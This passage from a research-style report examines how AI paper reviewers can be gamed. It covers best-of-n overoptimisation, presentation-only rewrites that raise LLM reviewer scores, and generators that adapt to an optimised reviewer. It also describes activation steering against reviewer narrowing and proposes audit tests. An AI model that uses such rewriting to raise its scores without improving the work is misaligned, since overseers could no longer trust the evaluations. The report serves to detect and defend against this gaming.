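Best-of-n selection can go wrong when n is too large, and Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to choose it. They convert each draft's score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of the highest-scoring of n drafts has the probability density n × u^(n−1). If q(u) is the average true quality of drafts at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected draft is

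∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

taken from 0 to 1. A developer who has one sample of drafts with both reviewer scores and trusted quality ratings can therefore estimate the result for any n without repeating the search. The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which expected quality stops rising.

They also tested a softer form of selection, which picks draft i with probability

e^(λ × sᵢ) / Σ e^(λ × sⱼ)

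where sᵢ is the draft's score and λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. With λ = 1, drafts that score 5, 6 and 7 have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. With λ = 0, the choice is random. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers, the score was misleading only for the top 5%. The best λ then gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n selection once n reached about 50.

The trusted ratings are the weak point. With n = 100, half of the selected drafts come from the top 0.7% of scores. If people rated 200 drafts chosen at random, only one or two would fall in that range, so the estimate would be least reliable for the drafts most likely to be selected. Rating more high-scoring drafts would help. The calibration also applies only to the generator that wrote the sample, so a model in training would need new ratings as its drafts changed.

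### Updating the reviewer

A new model can remove a known weakness. In Yang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harder to influence than Sonnet 4. But each version has its own preferences, and Guo's comparison showed that acceptance rates can change considerably between releases. After every update, an organiser should rerun the reviewer on a fixed set of ordinary papers to detect changes in strictness. Rerunning it on past exploits shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but finding new ones requires a new search.

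Changing only the scoring form gives little protection. Yang and colleagues took papers they had revised for the ICLR form and had Sonnet 4.5 score them with other conferences' forms. The revisions raised scores by 1.20 points on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10 (13% of the scale's range), 0.60 on NeurIPS's scale from 1 to 6 (12%) and 0.53 on ICML's (11%).

Updates can also introduce an unintended preference. For example, a developer who tunes a reviewer to satisfy its users could make it more lenient. In a user study of 38 sessions with MLR, the review system from *Beyond Imitation*, researchers tended to rate harsher reviews as less helpful (a correlation of −0.29) and were less willing to use the system again after receiving one (−0.31). With so few sessions, the 95% confidence intervals for both correlations just include zero.

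### Human reviews in training data

The simplest safeguard against drift in the reviewer itself is to keep human reviews in its training data. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, training on a mixture with 33% generated reviews caused narrowing, and a later round of training on official reviews undid most of it.

Reviews known to be human are getting harder to find, though. Ho and colleagues call their data "official" rather than "human" because recent reviews may contain undisclosed AI text. Reviews from before ChatGPT avoid this problem but don't cover recent topics. ICLR 2027 requires reviewers to write their initial reports without AI, so those reports could supply newer examples if reviewers follow the rule. Human reviews also preserve human biases, so this safeguard protects variety more than accuracy.

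Ho and colleagues tested a repair for a reviewer that has already narrowed, called activation steering. They took the model trained only on generated 2024 reviews and 500 papers with official reviews. For each paper, they subtracted the model's internal representation of its own review from its representation of the official one. The average of these differences is a vector v that points from the model's typical review toward an official one. As the model writes a new review, the method adds a quarter of v to its internal state h:

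h′ = h + 0.25 × v

The model's weights stay the same.

| Measure | Trained on official reviews | Trained on generated reviews | Generated reviews, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating entropy | 2.311 | 2.184 | 2.201 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Average distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| Ratings that match an official one | 74.55% | 72.53% | 73.42% |

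Steering restored about a fifth of the lost variety across papers and an eighth of the lost rating entropy. Both gains were somewhat larger than the variation between repeated runs. Reviews of the same paper became even more alike, possibly because the method adds the same vector to every review. The same pattern appeared when the team steered a model trained on official reviews from 2018 to 2025. If a conference ran a steered model three times on each paper, the three reviews would be more alike than those from an unsteered model, so steering can't replace a panel of different reviewers.

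### A test that a conference or laboratory could run

The test needs recent papers that the reviewer can't have seen in training, such as unpublished preprints. An editor or a writing model rewrites each one, changing only the presentation. People who don't know which version is the original then check that the methods, results and conclusions match. This check will remove some papers, since only 20 of 30 pairs passed in Yang's audit. The reviewer then scores both versions in new reviews that weren't used to choose the rewrite.

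The number of papers depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, δ, and on σ, the standard deviation of the change in score from one paper to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the 5% significance level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

If δ is Baumann's average gain of 0.45 points and σ is 1.5, the test needs 7.84 × (1.5/0.45)², or about 87 papers. If a third of the pairs fail the content check, it has to start with about 130.

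A small pilot would help set σ, because 1.5 may be too high. Baumann and colleagues used only 60 papers per condition and still found p-values below 0.001 in nearly every condition, which suggests a σ of about 1. In that case, 39 papers would be enough. Averaging several reviews of each version also reduces σ when the reviewer is noisy, but extra papers help more than extra reviews when it is consistent.

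A result that is not statistically significant doesn't mean the reviewer has passed. With 87 papers and a σ of 1.5, the 95% interval extends 0.32 points either side of the estimate, so a measured rise of 0.1 is consistent with a true rise of 0.4. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 points either side takes about 216 papers.

The test also needs papers whose scores should change, because a reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would be impossible to game but useless. Including versions with planted errors, as Teo and colleagues did, shows whether the score falls when the science gets worse.

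To find out whether a generator has adapted to one reviewer, a laboratory should compare that reviewer with a held-out one on the same papers. This takes a larger sample than measuring one reviewer's change in score, because both reviewers' changes are uncertain. If each change has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the two vary independently, detecting a difference of 0.45 points takes about 174 papers. If the held-out reviewer's scores also rise by 0.2 points, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points and the test needs about 565 papers.

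An AI research system should repeat the comparison after every round of training or selection, on a random sample of its current papers. The following scores are invented:

| Round | Optimised reviewer | Held-out reviewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The papers may still be improving through round 2, because the held-out score is rising too. In round 3 it falls while the optimised score keeps rising, which is a good reason to stop. Selection always favours papers that the optimised reviewer overrates, so a widening gap between the two scores does not by itself prove harm. Both reviewers should also rescore the round 0 papers each time, in case a provider has changed one of the models. Human readers who took no part in the earlier rounds should assess the final papers, because the two automated reviewers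 may share a preference, which would not show up in the gap.

### Should conferences wait?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. Before reviewing could be automated, they say, a system would have to preserve the diversity of expert opinion and leave no trivial way to raise the scores it gives without improving the science. Meeting both conditions would not be enough, because a conference would also have to decide who is accountable for a bad review. Before deployment, they would require adversarial testing, an acceptable rate of false alarms, and publication of the system's instructions and model version.

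The case for supervised use of AI in peer review now starts with the problems in human review. A second NeurIPS committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers, and many reviewers already use language models that no conference has tested. Waiting would leave these problems in place. Conferences can also study the tools they supervise. ICLR 2025 ran a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Baumann and colleagues, who praise the trial, report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

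The two positions overlap, because Baumann and colleagues accept AI assistance for human reviewers. They object to automating judgments that affect acceptance before the system has been evaluated. But advice can also affect acceptance. They write that a system that is trivial to game "should not influence acceptance decisions". Taken literally, this could rule out AAAI's unscored AI reviews, which changed some committee members' views of a paper. They also warn that people who see AI suggestions may defer to them, so reviews could become more alike even with a human in charge. ICML's randomised comparison is mildly reassuring, since allowing limited AI help had no detectable effect on scores or decisions.

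Supporters of automation could reply that the conditions hold AI to a standard that human reviewers don't meet, since groups of human reviewers have colluded to get each other's papers accepted. Baumann and colleagues answer that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, unlike those of a shared model. They also argue that the prospect of better models solving the problem doesn't justify deploying systems that fail today, and they cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

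Their conditions would be more useful if they specified how large a gain from rewriting is acceptable and how much diversity a system may lose. Requiring transparency also conflicts with requiring resistance to gaming, because authors who know the exact model and instructions can test their drafts on the same reviewer. A conference could give independent auditors full access before the deadline and publish the details after making its decisions.

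On current evidence, supervised use is easiest to defend for comments that a person can check, such as a possible error in a proof, and hardest to defend for scores. A trial could test this by asking volunteer authors for two versions of each paper, the original and one with only the presentation revised. The organisers would randomly assign the versions to mock committees with AI comments, AI scores or no AI help. If the revised versions gained more over the originals in committees with AI scores than in those without AI, the scores would be making gaming worse.
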